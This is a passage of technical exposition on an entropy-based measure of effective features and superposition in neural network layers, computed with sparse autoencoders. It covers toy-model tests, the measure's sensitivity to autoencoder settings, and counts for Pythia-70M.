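Norms may not be necessary just to count the features a layer holds. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues object that the Frobenius count requires a matrix linking known features to hidden dimensions, which real networks don't provide, and that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result.

They instead train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each latent activates over many inputs. Let p_j be latent j's share of the total. The number of effective features is

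F = exp(−Σ_j p_j ln p_j)

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If k latents have equal shares and the rest never activate, F is exactly k. With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, F is 2.83 (own calculation). Like the participation ratio, F needs no cut-off and gives less weight to small contributions. Dividing F by the number of hidden dimensions gives their measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than dimensions.

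Multiplying all activations by the same number leaves F unchanged, but F still depends on how each latent is scaled relative to the others. For example, two latents with equal shares give an F of 2. If we make one dictionary vector ten times as long and its activations ten times as small, the autoencoder reconstructs the same vectors, but F falls to 1.36 (own calculation). Bereska and colleagues avoid this in their autoencoders by tying the encoder and decoder weights, which fixes the scale of each vector for the same reason as in the toy model.

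They tested the entropy-based count on 100 toy models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and different levels of sparsity. The entropy-based count and the Frobenius count both had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values when applied directly to the toy models' weights. Then they hid the true features and trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on each model's hidden vectors. The entropy-based count still had a correlation of 0.94, but the Frobenius count, computed from the autoencoder's weights, gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per dimension when it should have given 1 to 4.

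This is good evidence that an autoencoder can recover the amount of superposition in a toy model without knowing the features. But the reference values also come from the toy models' weights, so the test doesn't show that the network can accurately recover each feature that contributes to the count. And a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the count is right.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. On a small network with 64 hidden neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into several latents. With a very strong penalty, the count collapsed. They recommend comparing networks only if they were measured with the same settings.

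Absolute counts for language models are correspondingly uncertain. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper reports 21,000 active latents but 5,600 effective features. One of its figures shows that layer's peak at about 10,000.

The entropy-based count also gives little weight to rare features. If the count is 5,600, adding a latent with a millionth of the total activation raises it by only about 0.03 (own calculation). This is reasonable for measuring how much of a layer's capacity is in use. But F provides almost no information about rare features, which the complete list that Elhage and colleagues hoped for would have to include.

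The count is more useful for comparing networks. Elimadi concluded from his toy networks that adversarial training reduces superposition. But Bereska and colleagues, who measured effective features in image classifiers, found that it raised the count to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them, so Elimadi's result may simply reflect the scarce capacity of his small networks.
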